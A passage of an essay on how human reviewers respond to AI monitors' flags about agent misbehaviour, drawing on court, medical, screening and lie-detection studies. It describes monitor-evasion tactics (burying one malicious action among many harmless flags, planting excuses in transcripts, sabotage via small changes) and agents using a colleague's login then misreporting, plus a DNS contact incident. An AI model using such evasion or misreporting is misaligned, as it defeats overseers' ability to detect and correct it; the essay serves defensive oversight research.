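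The safest shares of actions to hold also can't serve as targets for a real system. Turan chose difficult actions, and 83 of the 125 were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A guard that held only a third of all the actions would have let many dangerous ones through. Where nearly every action is harmless, the safest share to hold would probably be far lower.

Turan also simulated an attack in which one malicious action follows a stream of harmless ones. When the guard held 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions got the malicious one approved 40% of the time. The attack began to work only at about 100 harmless actions when the guard held 26%. An agent trying to hide something from a monitor could similarly trigger many harmless flags first. A developer could defend against this by treating an unusual burst of flags from one agent as suspicious.

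### Sending reviewers fewer or clearer flags

Raising the threshold for a flag is the simplest way to shorten the queue, but the monitor then misses more cases. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured this effect for a detector of false successes, cases in which a customer-service agent says it has completed a task when it has not. When the detector flagged 10% of transcripts, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. When it flagged 5%, it caught 51%, and 72% of its flags were correct.

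For every 100 false successes, the stricter threshold spares reviewers about 52 false alarms but also removes 21 real cases from the queue. Reviewers are unlikely to make up for that loss by paying closer attention to the shorter queue. A reviewer who recognised 70% of the real cases in the longer queue would find about 50, and a reviewer with the shorter queue would have to recognise almost every real case to find as many. The stricter threshold could be more worthwhile for serious misbehaviour if it is rarer than false success, which occurred in about 7% of the transcripts the detector sorted, because false alarms are a much bigger burden when real cases are rarer.

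Screening out unimportant warnings has had some success in primary care. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, providers accepted 40% of the 24,849 alerts from software that did this, a high rate compared with the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed. But providers still overrode some alerts inappropriately.

Grading flags by severity keeps less urgent ones available without giving them equal prominence. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites Paterno and colleagues' comparison of two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. At the hospital that graded warnings by severity, clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe ones, compared with 34% at the hospital that did not. Because the comparison covers only two hospitals, other differences between them, such as how easy it was to override a warning, could explain part of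 this gap.

Reviewers may also give a severity label less weight if most alerts with that label are false. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts labelled "very severe". One combination of blood thinners accounted for half of these alerts. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3% of cases, so most overrides were probably reasonable. A developer should therefore check how often its most serious flags are correct, and downgrade any type that rarely is.

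The evidence for limiting each reviewer's caseload is weaker. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported being less vigilant, than nurses who received fewer than 10. However, busier wards may differ in other ways. Anthropic's reviewers read only around 50 transcripts a week, so exhaustion may be a smaller problem for them than the rarity of real cases, which a smaller caseload would not change.

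Many other attempts to help people find rare targets have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of an image they haven't looked at. Having two people search has produced mixed results, partly because the second person tends to miss the same targets as the first.

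### Planting known cases

A developer can also show reviewers misbehaviour more often by adding realistic transcripts that it already knows contain it. Many airports do something similar with a system called threat image projection, which inserts stored images of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test.

Laboratory evidence that planted cases improve detection is fairly good. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, 32 students searched for two rare letters among similar ones. They found 68% of the rare letters in an ordinary session and 76% in a session with planted targets, without significantly more false alarms. Eye tracking showed that they did not inspect more letters before giving up. The planted targets seemed to work by drawing their eyes towards letters that resembled the ones planted most often.

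But people improved only at finding what the researchers planted. When every planted target was the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. A developer that planted only stolen passwords might therefore make its reviewers better only at spotting stolen passwords. It would need to plant many kinds of misbehaviour, and could still miss a kind that nobody has thought of.

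Planted cases can also make people readier to report a target without making them better at recognising one. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) compared having two people read each image with having one person read it and spend the time saved on extra images that always contained a target. The extra images raised the share with targets from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, they increased both correct detections and false alarms, with no convincing improvement in readers' ability to tell images with targets from those without. Chen and Howe therefore advised against trying the method in clinics. The experiments were small, with 14 initial readers in each, but they suggest that a developer should count needless escalations as well as correct ones.

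Raising the base rate this way gives reviewers much more to read. In the invented queue of 7 real cases and 50 false alarms, the developer would have to plant 43 cases for half the queue to contain misbehaviour, which would add 75% to their work. Planting 10 would add 18% and raise the share of cases with misbehaviour from 13% to about 25%.

Planting cases also lets the developer measure reviewers, because it knows the right answers and can count what they miss. Some of the planted transcripts should be harmless but look suspicious, because otherwise a reviewer who escalated everything would get a perfect score.

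A reviewer's score can be misleading when it is based on few planted cases. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%. If airport screeners score too low, European rules at many airports require them to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. A developer that judged individual reviewers on 20 cases each would often penalise the wrong people.

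Planted cases are also misleading if reviewers can recognise them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic in some way. For example, a weapon might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. They judged 65% of the images of loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of the images of bags.

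Screeners at the airport caught 88% of planted threats on average. If they caught all of the unrealistic ones, they caught only about 82% of the rest, so the official score would overstate how well they find real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues also warn that screeners may start looking for signs of a fake instead of for threats.

Fake transcripts could have similar giveaways. The project might have no history, or the reviewer might try to contact the owner of a stolen password and find that no such person exists. Reviewers might then recognise a test without judging the agent's behaviour. Adapting transcripts of real incidents would help, as would briefing the colleagues whom a reviewer might contact. Evans and colleagues used real mammograms with invented names, and none of the radiologists reported recognising one as a test during normal work. The researchers revealed a planted case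 only when a radiologist tried to report it as abnormal. A developer could likewise wait until a reviewer escalates a planted case, then reveal it before investigators spend time on it.

Planting many cases to keep reviewers alert can also make their usual miss rate look lower than it is. The radiologists missed 12% of cancers when half of the cases were cancers, but 30% in their ordinary work. If a developer filled the queue with planted cases for one week and reviewers missed few of them, it could not assume that they did as well during the rest of the year. The score would remain valid only if the developer kept planting cases at the same rate.

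## Whether explanations change deference

A developer can use planted cases to find out whether its reviewers miss real misbehaviour or escalate harmless work. If they do, one possible remedy is to change the information reviewers get with each flag. An explanation can make reviewers agree with the monitor more often whether or not the monitor is right, or only when it is right. It can also let them check a flag faster.

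Suppose reviewers who know only that the monitor flagged a transcript escalate 60% of real cases and 20% of false alarms. If an explanation raises the rates to 75% and 35%, reviewers comply with the monitor more often but are no better at telling real cases from false alarms. In the earlier queue of 7 real cases and 50 false alarms, they would catch about one more real case and start seven or eight more needless investigations. That may be worthwhile if missed cases are very harmful, but the developer could get the same result by telling reviewers to escalate more readily.

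If the explanation instead raises the figures to 75% and 20%, it has improved reviewers' judgement. If the figures stay the same but each review takes six minutes instead of ten, reviewers can read more cases.

### Judges who ignored the explanation

A judge who receives a PSA report sees the facts behind the score but not which of them determined the recommendation. Yacoby and colleagues used counterfactual explanations to test whether this information would matter to judges. These explanations state how a defendant would have to differ for the tool to recommend something else. For example, one more missed court date might move a defendant from the most lenient option to a monthly phone call.

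Eight sitting judges from two states took part. They had between 3 and 26.5 years on the bench, and all worked in districts that used the PSA. In video interviews of about an hour, they thought aloud while deciding an average of 4.4 invented cases, which the researchers had modelled on real ones from Iowa. For each defendant, the judge made a decision with the ordinary PSA information, then saw the counterfactuals and could revise the decision.

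At first, judges nearly always mistook the hypothetical changes for new facts. Some wanted to know more about a pending charge that did not exist. Once they understood that these changes weren't real, they ignored the explanations and kept their original decisions. One asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?"

Better instructions did not help. After the first four judges misread the counterfactuals, the researchers gave the other four a live presentation with examples of how to use them. Nearly all of these judges could then explain the idea, but they responded to the cases in the same way as the first four.

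Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is the reason. Lawyers often ask what would have happened otherwise, for example whether a victim would have escaped injury if the defendant had taken more care. Such questions are about the defendant's conduct, but the PSA's counterfactuals are about how the tool works. Some judges also had little interest in the score to begin with. They cared more about the charge and the record, and one thought the PSA was "totally not valid" for domestic violence cases.

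One judge did see a use for the explanations. If an old missed court date had changed the recommendation, the judge could ask about it at the hearing and might give it less weight if the defendant had since been through treatment. The judge would also trust the tool less if one small change moved its recommendation by several levels.

Eight interviews can't show how common these reactions are. The judges also committed to a decision before seeing the explanation, which probably made them less likely to change it.

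A monitor could produce a similar explanation, such as "without the step where the agent used a colleague's password, the suspicion score would fall from 0.87 to 0.15". A reviewer might object, as the judges did, that the agent did use the password. A more useful counterfactual would name something the reviewer can look up, such as "this would be harmless if the password's owner had agreed". Lumbroso argues that every consequential choice an AI agent makes should come with a condition of this kind, because someone else can then test the condition and may find out if it was invented.

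### Explanations that make people agree

The judges disregarded the explanations, but experiments with members of the public show that people can find explanations convincing even when the AI is wrong. Many earlier studies missed this problem because their AI was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people agree with it would have improved their scores.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) removed that advantage by using an AI about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer.

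On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI alone was right 84% of the time. Accuracy was 89% for people who saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% for those who also saw highlighted words. Highlights that a researcher picked by hand worked no better than the AI's own.

The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily see its mistakes.

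Bansal and colleagues also showed people the evidence for two competing answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

Written explanations from language models pose the same problem. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot. The researchers used real language models to write explanations for both right and wrong answers, and added links to sources in half the cases.

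| What came with the chatbot's answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 67% | 78% |
| **An explanation** | 78% | 83% |
| **Links to sources** | 73% | 68% |
| **Both** | 80% | 77% |

At the start, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, although people clicked on them only about a quarter of the time. But when people got both an explanation and links, agreement with wrong answers was 77%, almost as high as with neither.

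People also relied less on the chatbot's wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. A monitor's rationale could help reviewers in the same way if its mistakes were visible, but a reviewer could not notice a fact that the monitor had left out.

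*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments, measuring effects in standard deviations so that studies with different performance scores could be compared. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference.

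Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more than explanations did. The combination did 0.46 better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, explanations won't make up for reviewers who can't recognise misbehaviour.

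*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer analysis that used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers on generative AI, seems more favourable to explanations. It found that people gained more from AI in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. The gain was measured against people working alone, and on decision tasks the AI was on average better than they were, so explanations could have produced the extra gain merely by making people agree with the AI more often. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in other ways.

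### When checking is easier than doing the work again

An explanation can reduce over-reliance if it makes mistakes easy to find. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose whether to check a machine by weighing the effort against the benefit. In a simplified form, a person checks if

*p* × *L* > *c*

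where *p* is the chance that the machine is wrong, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and *c* the effort of checking. An explanation that takes as long to verify as the task takes to do leaves *c* unchanged, so people have no more reason to check than before.

The researchers tested this with 731 people and a set of mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and an AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. For some participants, it also highlighted its path. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

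In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path had no clear effect on how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide and took a lot of work to solve, it made people accept wrong answers less often. But describing the same path in words ("left, up, right, up") worked no better than giving no explanation, because people had to trace each word on the maze.

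People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one. When the part of the path beyond the wall was blue, a group of 15 people accepted no wrong answers. The blue made the errors obvious, but a developer can't simply copy this method, because the researchers knew where the AI had gone wrong. A monitor that could detect the error in its own flag would not have raised it.

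Content moderators do work that more closely resembles flag review. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), Calabrese, Neves and colleagues asked 25 professional moderators from Snapchat to judge 2,400 posts each. The moderators saw a third of the posts without an explanation and a third with a general description of the rule the post supposedly broke. In the remaining third, coloured labels marked the relevant words, for example as the target of an attack or as a dehumanising comparison.

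The general description did not make moderators faster. Afterwards, 80% said they had looked at it only when in doubt, and 12% said they had ignored it. The labelled words saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, with no significant loss of accuracy, even on posts where the labels were wrong.

Pointing reviewers to the right place could save far more time in a transcript with hundreds of steps than in a short post, which needs little searching. But 90% of the posts in the experiment broke the rules, and moderators who mostly saw false alarms might have used the labels differently.

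Explanations that speed up checking can also give people false confidence. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models highlight the facts in a question that their answers relied on. The highlights cut the time people took to check an answer from 62 seconds to 47 and helped them recognise right answers, but also tended to make them accept wrong ones. An answer can refer to real facts and still draw the wrong conclusion from them, and the highlights may make it look more careful than it is.

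### Quotations without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the closest test of different flag formats. Participants checked whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web for each sentence, chosen quotations, written its reasoning, and given a verdict with a confidence level. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups of about 72 people each. They compared the groups on 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was low, because those most needed a human decision.

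People who saw the search results and the chosen quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, did best overall. When the fact-checker was right, these people were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the fact-checker was right. But when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than without help. Search results alone made no difference, so the AI seems to have helped by picking out the right passages.

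These quotations came without an answer, unlike the highlights that Nguyen and colleagues tested. That may be why they did not mislead people, though the tasks differed in other ways. The improvement was modest, and because the experiment tested nine kinds of help, one could have looked good partly by luck. Accuracy was higher still in a follow-up with 264 people, but many of them could have had practice from the earlier rounds.

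By a later round, practice had made people much better at the task when working alone, and the quotations no longer helped them. The full package of quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than no help. A format that helps new reviewers may therefore be useless or harmful to the same reviewers a year later.

### Deciding before seeing the verdict

Another way to limit deference is to delay the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed 199 people photographs of meals in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others saw it only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

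When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the groups that faced a delay or an extra step. The groups with a delay or extra step also picked the correct ingredient more often, 27% of the time compared with 8%. But people with no AI picked it 49% of the time, so the delay or extra step removed only part of the harm.

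Across all the meals, whether the AI's suggestion was right or wrong, the delayed groups were no more accurate than people who saw the suggestion immediately. They must have lost about as much accuracy when the AI was right as they gained when it was wrong. The three methods did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a pause. People also found these methods more complex to use.

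A reviewer who must decide before seeing a flag has to read the whole transcript without guidance, which takes the effort that the monitor should save. A compromise would be to first show the reviewer a few transcript steps quoted in the flag, without the monitor's verdict or reasoning, and ask for a written probability that the agent misbehaved. The reviewer would then see the rest of the flag and could change the estimate.

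If a reviewer's estimate rose from 20% to 50%, the 30-point change would measure how far the reviewer had moved towards the monitor's view. It would not include any effect of the quotations themselves, since the monitor chose them. The developer should therefore include quoted steps from some unflagged transcripts, or reviewers will treat every quotation as an accusation.

Writing down an estimate could also make people reluctant to abandon it. One judge interviewed by Yacoby and colleagues said that a counterfactual would only leave him "more firmly convinced" of his original decision. Developers should check whether reviewers who write down an estimate first also start rejecting correct flags.

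### One flag in four forms

In an invented 300-step version of the earlier password case, the agent can't open a file at step 140. At step 143 it finds the login of a colleague, Dana, and uses it. Its final report at step 300 mentions only that it fixed a permission error. The monitor flags the transcript, but this is a false alarm because the monitor missed step 6, where the agent read project instructions that allow it to use Dana's account for this file.

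| Form of the flag | What the reviewer receives | What the reviewer can check quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Category** | "Unauthorised access" | Nothing specific |
| **Score** | "Suspicion: 0.87" | Nothing about this case |
| **Written rationale** | "The agent knowingly bypassed a restriction with a colleague's login, then concealed this in its report." | The claims, but only after finding the steps behind them |
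| **Quotations** | Step 140: "Permission denied." Step 143: "Dana's login is here, so I'll use it." Step 300: "Permission error fixed." | Whether these steps happened, and what came just before and after them |

The "reason" field in OpenAI's alerts gives at most a category, which can get the case to the right specialist but doesn't help that person decide. Reading all 300 steps of the transcript at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes, so a busy reviewer might just guess.

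The suspicion score helps reviewers decide which transcript to read first, but it gives them no way to find any mistake the monitor made, and it is easy to misread. In the earlier example, only 13% of the flags that reached a reviewer were real, so a score of 0.87 doesn't mean an 87% chance of misbehaviour. If the developer wants to show a number, "about one in eight flags with this score has turned out to be real" would be more informative, provided the developer has enough confirmed cases to work that out.

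The written rationale is the most persuasive form of explanation. "Knowingly", "bypassed" and "concealed" are interpretations, and the final report may be brief without concealing anything. A reviewer who reads the rationale first will probably interpret the transcript with it in mind. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations like this increased agreement with both right and wrong answers.

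Some misbehaviour is hard to see without a rationale, though. An agent might weaken a safety test through a dozen small changes that each look harmless when quoted alone. The reviewer then needs an explanation of how the changes fit together. The developer could make such a rationale easier to check by requiring a step number for every claim and a statement of what would make the behaviour innocent. If an agent used Dana's login, for example, the statement could be "harmless if the agent had permission to use Dana's login", and the reviewer would know to search for that permission.

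Reviewers can check a flag fastest when the explanation quotes the transcript. Reading the quoted steps and the five on either side of each means reading about 20 steps, which takes a little over three minutes. The developer's software should copy the quotations directly from the transcript so that the monitor can't misquote it. The quotations should also include actions and tool results, because the agent's own account of what it did may be wrong.

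Even so, those 20 steps leave out step 6, which contains the fact that clears the agent. A reviewer who trusted the selection would escalate a false alarm even though the quotations are accurate, much as people accepted wrong answers with accurate highlights. Searching for "Dana" might turn up the instructions in seconds, but only if the reviewer thinks to do it.

The monitor should therefore also find and quote the strongest evidence that the agent was allowed to do what it did. Experiments on presenting alternatives give this idea mixed support. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that showing people a model's two candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right, but had no significant effect on questions it had got wrong. When Jain and colleagues showed people two full arguments for opposite verdicts,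 accuracy did not improve. Short quotations on both sides are probably better than a written debate.

On this evidence, the best flag would first show quotations for and against misbehaviour, then collect the reviewer's estimate, and only then show a short rationale and the score. Nobody seems to have tested that combination on transcripts of AI agents.

### An experiment to compare the forms

A developer could test the four forms of the flag on planted transcripts, some with real misbehaviour and some that only look suspicious. Four reviewers would read each transcript, each with a different form of the flag, and the developer would record their decisions and how long they took.

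If written rationales mainly persuade, reviewers who see them should escalate more real cases and more harmless ones than reviewers who see only a category. If quotations help reviewers check a flag, reviewers who see them should escalate more real cases and fewer harmless ones, or make equally good decisions in less time.

Suppose reviewers with a written rationale escalate 30% of harmless cases and 60% of real ones, and the developer hopes that quotations will change these figures to 15% and 75%. The developer needs about 121 harmless transcripts and 152 real ones to have an 80% chance of detecting each difference. Reading all 273 in four forms takes 1,092 reviews, or about 22 weeks at 50 a week. Comparing only rationales and quotations would take 11 weeks. Reviewers should see these transcripts mixed in with ordinary flags, because otherwise they would soon learn that more than half are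 real. Mixing them in would make the test take longer.

The test should include harmless transcripts like the one above, where the fact that clears the agent is far from the quoted steps, and real cases in which the monitor quotes the wrong steps. If quotations help only when the monitor has chosen them well, reviewers are relying on its choice of passages instead of its verdict. The developer would then need to improve how the monitor chooses passages, or require reviewers to search the transcript themselves before deciding.

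After several months, the developer should repeat the comparison with the same reviewers and new transcripts, because the people who checked Gemini's sentences stopped benefiting from quotations as they gained experience.

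## How far evidence from courts applies to flags about AI

Until developers test their own reviewers in this way, anyone predicting how reviewers will respond to flags has to rely on evidence from other settings. Two experiments resemble the reviewer's task more than a bail hearing does. In one, people decided whether to accuse a stranger of lying after an algorithm had judged the stranger's statement. In the other, people tried to work out when an AI was wrong.

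### Accusing someone of lying

Most people hesitate to call someone a liar. They are bad at spotting lies, and a false accusation can harm both the accused and the accuser. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an algorithm weakens this reluctance. The researchers collected 1,536 statements about weekend plans, half of them lies, and trained a language model to identify the lies. It was right 67% of the time, catching 81% of the lies but also labelling 47% of the true statements as lies.

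Each of 2,040 people then read one statement and earned a 50 pence bonus if they judged it correctly. They knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the statement's author money. The researchers divided them into four equal groups. One group judged without the algorithm, another always saw its verdict, and a third could buy the verdict for five pence.

| Group | Accused the author | Accused when the verdict was "lie" | Accused when the verdict was "truth" | Accusations that were right |
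|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No algorithm** | 19% | – | – | 41% |
| **Everyone saw the verdict** | 30% | 40% | 13% | 61% |
| **Verdict for sale** | 32% | 85% of buyers | 6% of buyers | 51% |

Only 31% of the third group paid to see the verdict, but those who did nearly always followed it. People who were shown the verdict without asking for it were much less willing to accuse someone because of it.

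The fourth group could also ask for the verdict, but the researchers then told them it was unavailable. Those who had asked made accusations 28% of the time, compared with 21% for those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. So buyers don't seem to have been much more inclined to accuse people already. They tended to think the algorithm was better than the average person and than themselves. Having paid for an answer may also have made them more eager to use it.

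Von Schenk and colleagues infer that, when everyone saw the algorithm's verdict, the people who would have asked for it followed it and the rest ignored it. If 31% of people behaved like the buyers and the rest kept accusing 19% of authors, the group would have accused 40% of the authors whose statements the algorithm called lies and 15% of the other authors, close to the actual 40% and 13%. Smaller shifts across everyone could produce the same totals, so this is only a plausible reading. But it gives developers a reason to look at each reviewer separately, because a moderate average could come from a few people who escalate every flag and many who ignore them.

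Seeing the algorithm's verdict affected people judging lies much more than seeing the PSA affected judges in Utah. People who saw the verdict agreed with it 57% of the time. Those who didn't see it agreed about 41% of the time, assuming they accused equally often whatever the verdict would have been. In Utah, seeing the PSA raised judges' agreement only from 42% to 48%. The judges had a police statement, access to criminal records and experience of similar cases, whereas the people judging lies had a few sentences from a stranger and did no better than chance on their own. A reviewer who opens a transcript from an unfamiliar project is probably somewhere between these two groups.

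Following the algorithm also helped. For every 100 statements, people without it made about 8 correct accusations and 11 false ones, while people who always saw its verdict made about 18 correct accusations and 12 false ones. People who saw the verdict were still right only 56% of the time, compared with 67% for the algorithm, mostly because they often did not accuse when it flagged a statement.

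That benefit depended on lies being common. If lies are rare, an algorithm that wrongly flags 47% of honest people would produce almost entirely false accusations.

### Checking an AI that is usually right

Scalable oversight is the attempt to let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested some simple methods for it. They worried that people who expect an AI to be right will favour whatever supports its answer, so they told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

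In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they wrote down an answer and a probability, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 about it, and could then change their minds. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of the four.

People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so anyone who copied its answers would have done slightly better. The published counts show that people ended up with the right answer on about 82% of the questions the model got right and 38% of those it got wrong.

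People could partly tell good answers from bad ones. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model's own answer was wrong. In 40 of them, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20, the model switched to the right answer by itself. A reviewer who could question the monitor might catch some errors in the same way, but a reviewer who has only a written flag can't.

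Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They moved less towards the model's answer than the other participants did, and they did better on the questions it had got wrong. But their overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73%, compared with 69%). Telling people they could earn a £6 bonus for questioning the model well made no detectable difference either.

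In the second experiment, people got long answers from GPT-4 and could research the claims online. Some also got guidance from the model on how to do the research. The guidance didn't help overall, and people in both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Looking things up therefore doesn't reliably protect people from a mistaken verdict.

These participants judged answers, which they expected to be right. A reviewer who has learned that most flags are false expects a flag to be wrong, and the same bias could lead them to find innocent explanations and become surer of a wrong dismissal. Developers should therefore be careful about what they tell new reviewers. Telling them "most of these are nothing" is accurate, but it may affect how they read the transcripts.

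Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more hopeful 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI did better than either people or the AI alone. They concluded that the participants probably did well partly because they knew things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Reviewers will lose some of their advantage over monitors for the same reason, but they will probably keep it longest for facts outside the transcript, such as whether a colleague agreed to lend a password.

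### Where flags differ from risk scores

Reviewers can often check a flag against the transcript, whereas judges can't check a prediction about a defendant. Reviewers should therefore be less likely than judges to accept a wrong assessment, and more likely to accept a correct one.

Rein (2026) notes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in agents' written reasoning and logs. In one incident Rein cites, an OpenAI agent contacted an outside chatbot through DNS, the internet's address-lookup system. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that.

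Some flags are harder to check. If a monitor flags an agent for possibly doing poor work on purpose, there may be no single step that proves it, and the auditors in Shenoy and colleagues' experiment could barely recognise such sabotage. Reviewers of these flags are in much the same position as judges.

Agents can also influence the evidence against them. A defendant can't rewrite a record of missed court dates, but an agent writes much of what the monitor and the reviewer read. Rein thinks current AIs are still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, but recommends treating everything an agent writes as untrusted and protecting the systems that record and display transcripts as carefully as other security-critical software. A good excuse in the transcript gives the reviewer a reason to dismiss a correct flag, which reduces deference to the monitor. The excuse can also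 stop the monitor from raising a flag at all, as probably would have happened in the serious incident that Anthropic reported in September 2026.

Monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, particularly if both come from the same underlying model. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues on activation oracles, AI tools that read a model's internal activity. The researchers built one oracle on a model fixated on Italian food and another on a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss its own model's fixation but caught the other's. The same pattern appeared with 20 models that had secret words.

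This is only a hint of what might happen with flags, because fixations on food aren't misbehaviour and most of the monitors developers have described read text rather than internal activity. Shared blind spots would make it more dangerous to trust the absence of a flag, since the monitor would be least reliable on the agents most like itself, but they would give people no reason to trust a flag more or less. Courts have a milder version of this problem. The risk score and the judge's file both depend on police and court records, so an error in those records can make both wrong.

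Who employs the reviewer also matters. Judges gain nothing if a defendant turns out to be innocent, but a reviewer may work for the company whose model was flagged and may own shares in it. Such a reviewer has a reason to dismiss the flag if escalating it could delay a product. But a safety researcher may have taken the job to find real misbehaviour, and would get credit for finding it. Anthropic's wrongly dismissed flags don't show which motive is stronger. That may depend on whether escalations go to a safety team or to the managers who want to release the model.

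In many courtrooms someone argues for release, but a wrongly flagged agent has no lawyer. If nobody speaks for the agent, reviewers are likely to accept more false flags, though lawyers may affect deference less than one would expect. Seeing the PSA raised judges' agreement with it by about the same amount in Utah, where they decided without hearing from either side, as in Dane County, where the defence also received the PSA.

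The lie-detection experiment suggests another reason why reviewers might accept flags readily. People hesitated to accuse when an accusation could cost the accused person money, and an agent has no money to lose. Reviewers might still hesitate when a flag reflects badly on the employee who gave the agent its task. That employee may also be the closest thing the agent has to a lawyer, since employees know their own projects and want the agent back at work. A developer could ask the employee for an explanation before the reviewer decides, though someone would need to check it.

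Judges and reviewers of AI flags both get little feedback, and what they do get pushes judges towards strictness and reviewers towards dismissing flags. A developer can give reviewers more feedback by planting cases with known answers among the real ones, which a court cannot do for judges.

### The case against the comparison

A sceptic could argue that we can learn nothing useful about reviewers from courts because the two settings differ so much, and that applying a figure from a Wisconsin courtroom to an AI company is little better than guessing. The PSA adds up nine facts that the judge can read on the same page, whereas a monitor works through hundreds of steps and may be better at analysing the code than the person who checks its flags. Judges have a statute that lists what to consider, and judges in Kentucky and Virginia used the same kind of tool for years. Reviewers have a new job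 with few settled rules, and their monitor may change several times a year.

Before seeing the machine's verdict, the Utah judges and the people judging lies agreed with it at almost the same rate, but the verdict moved the second group nearly three times as far. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the court data, which is a good reason not to apply numbers from courts to flags about AI.

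The objection is less convincing about patterns. Doctors, programmers and people trying to detect lies have little in common with judges, but all these groups changed some decisions to match a machine, and studies that compared individuals usually found large differences between them. A pattern that appears in such different settings probably doesn't depend on anything specific to courts. In courts, researchers could also follow professionals for years as they made decisions with real consequences, which most of the experiments didn't allow.

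The sceptic's one remaining strong objection is that the machines in these studies were only moderately accurate. The lie detector was right 67% of the time and GPT-3.5 75%, and the PSA may have been a weak predictor in Dane County. None of this evidence covers a monitor that is far better than its reviewers at understanding what an agent did. Reviewers would probably defer to such a monitor more, and rightly, except on facts it had no access to. Its rare mistakes would also be very hard to catch. Only experiments with current monitors can show how people respond to them.

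### What outsiders can verify

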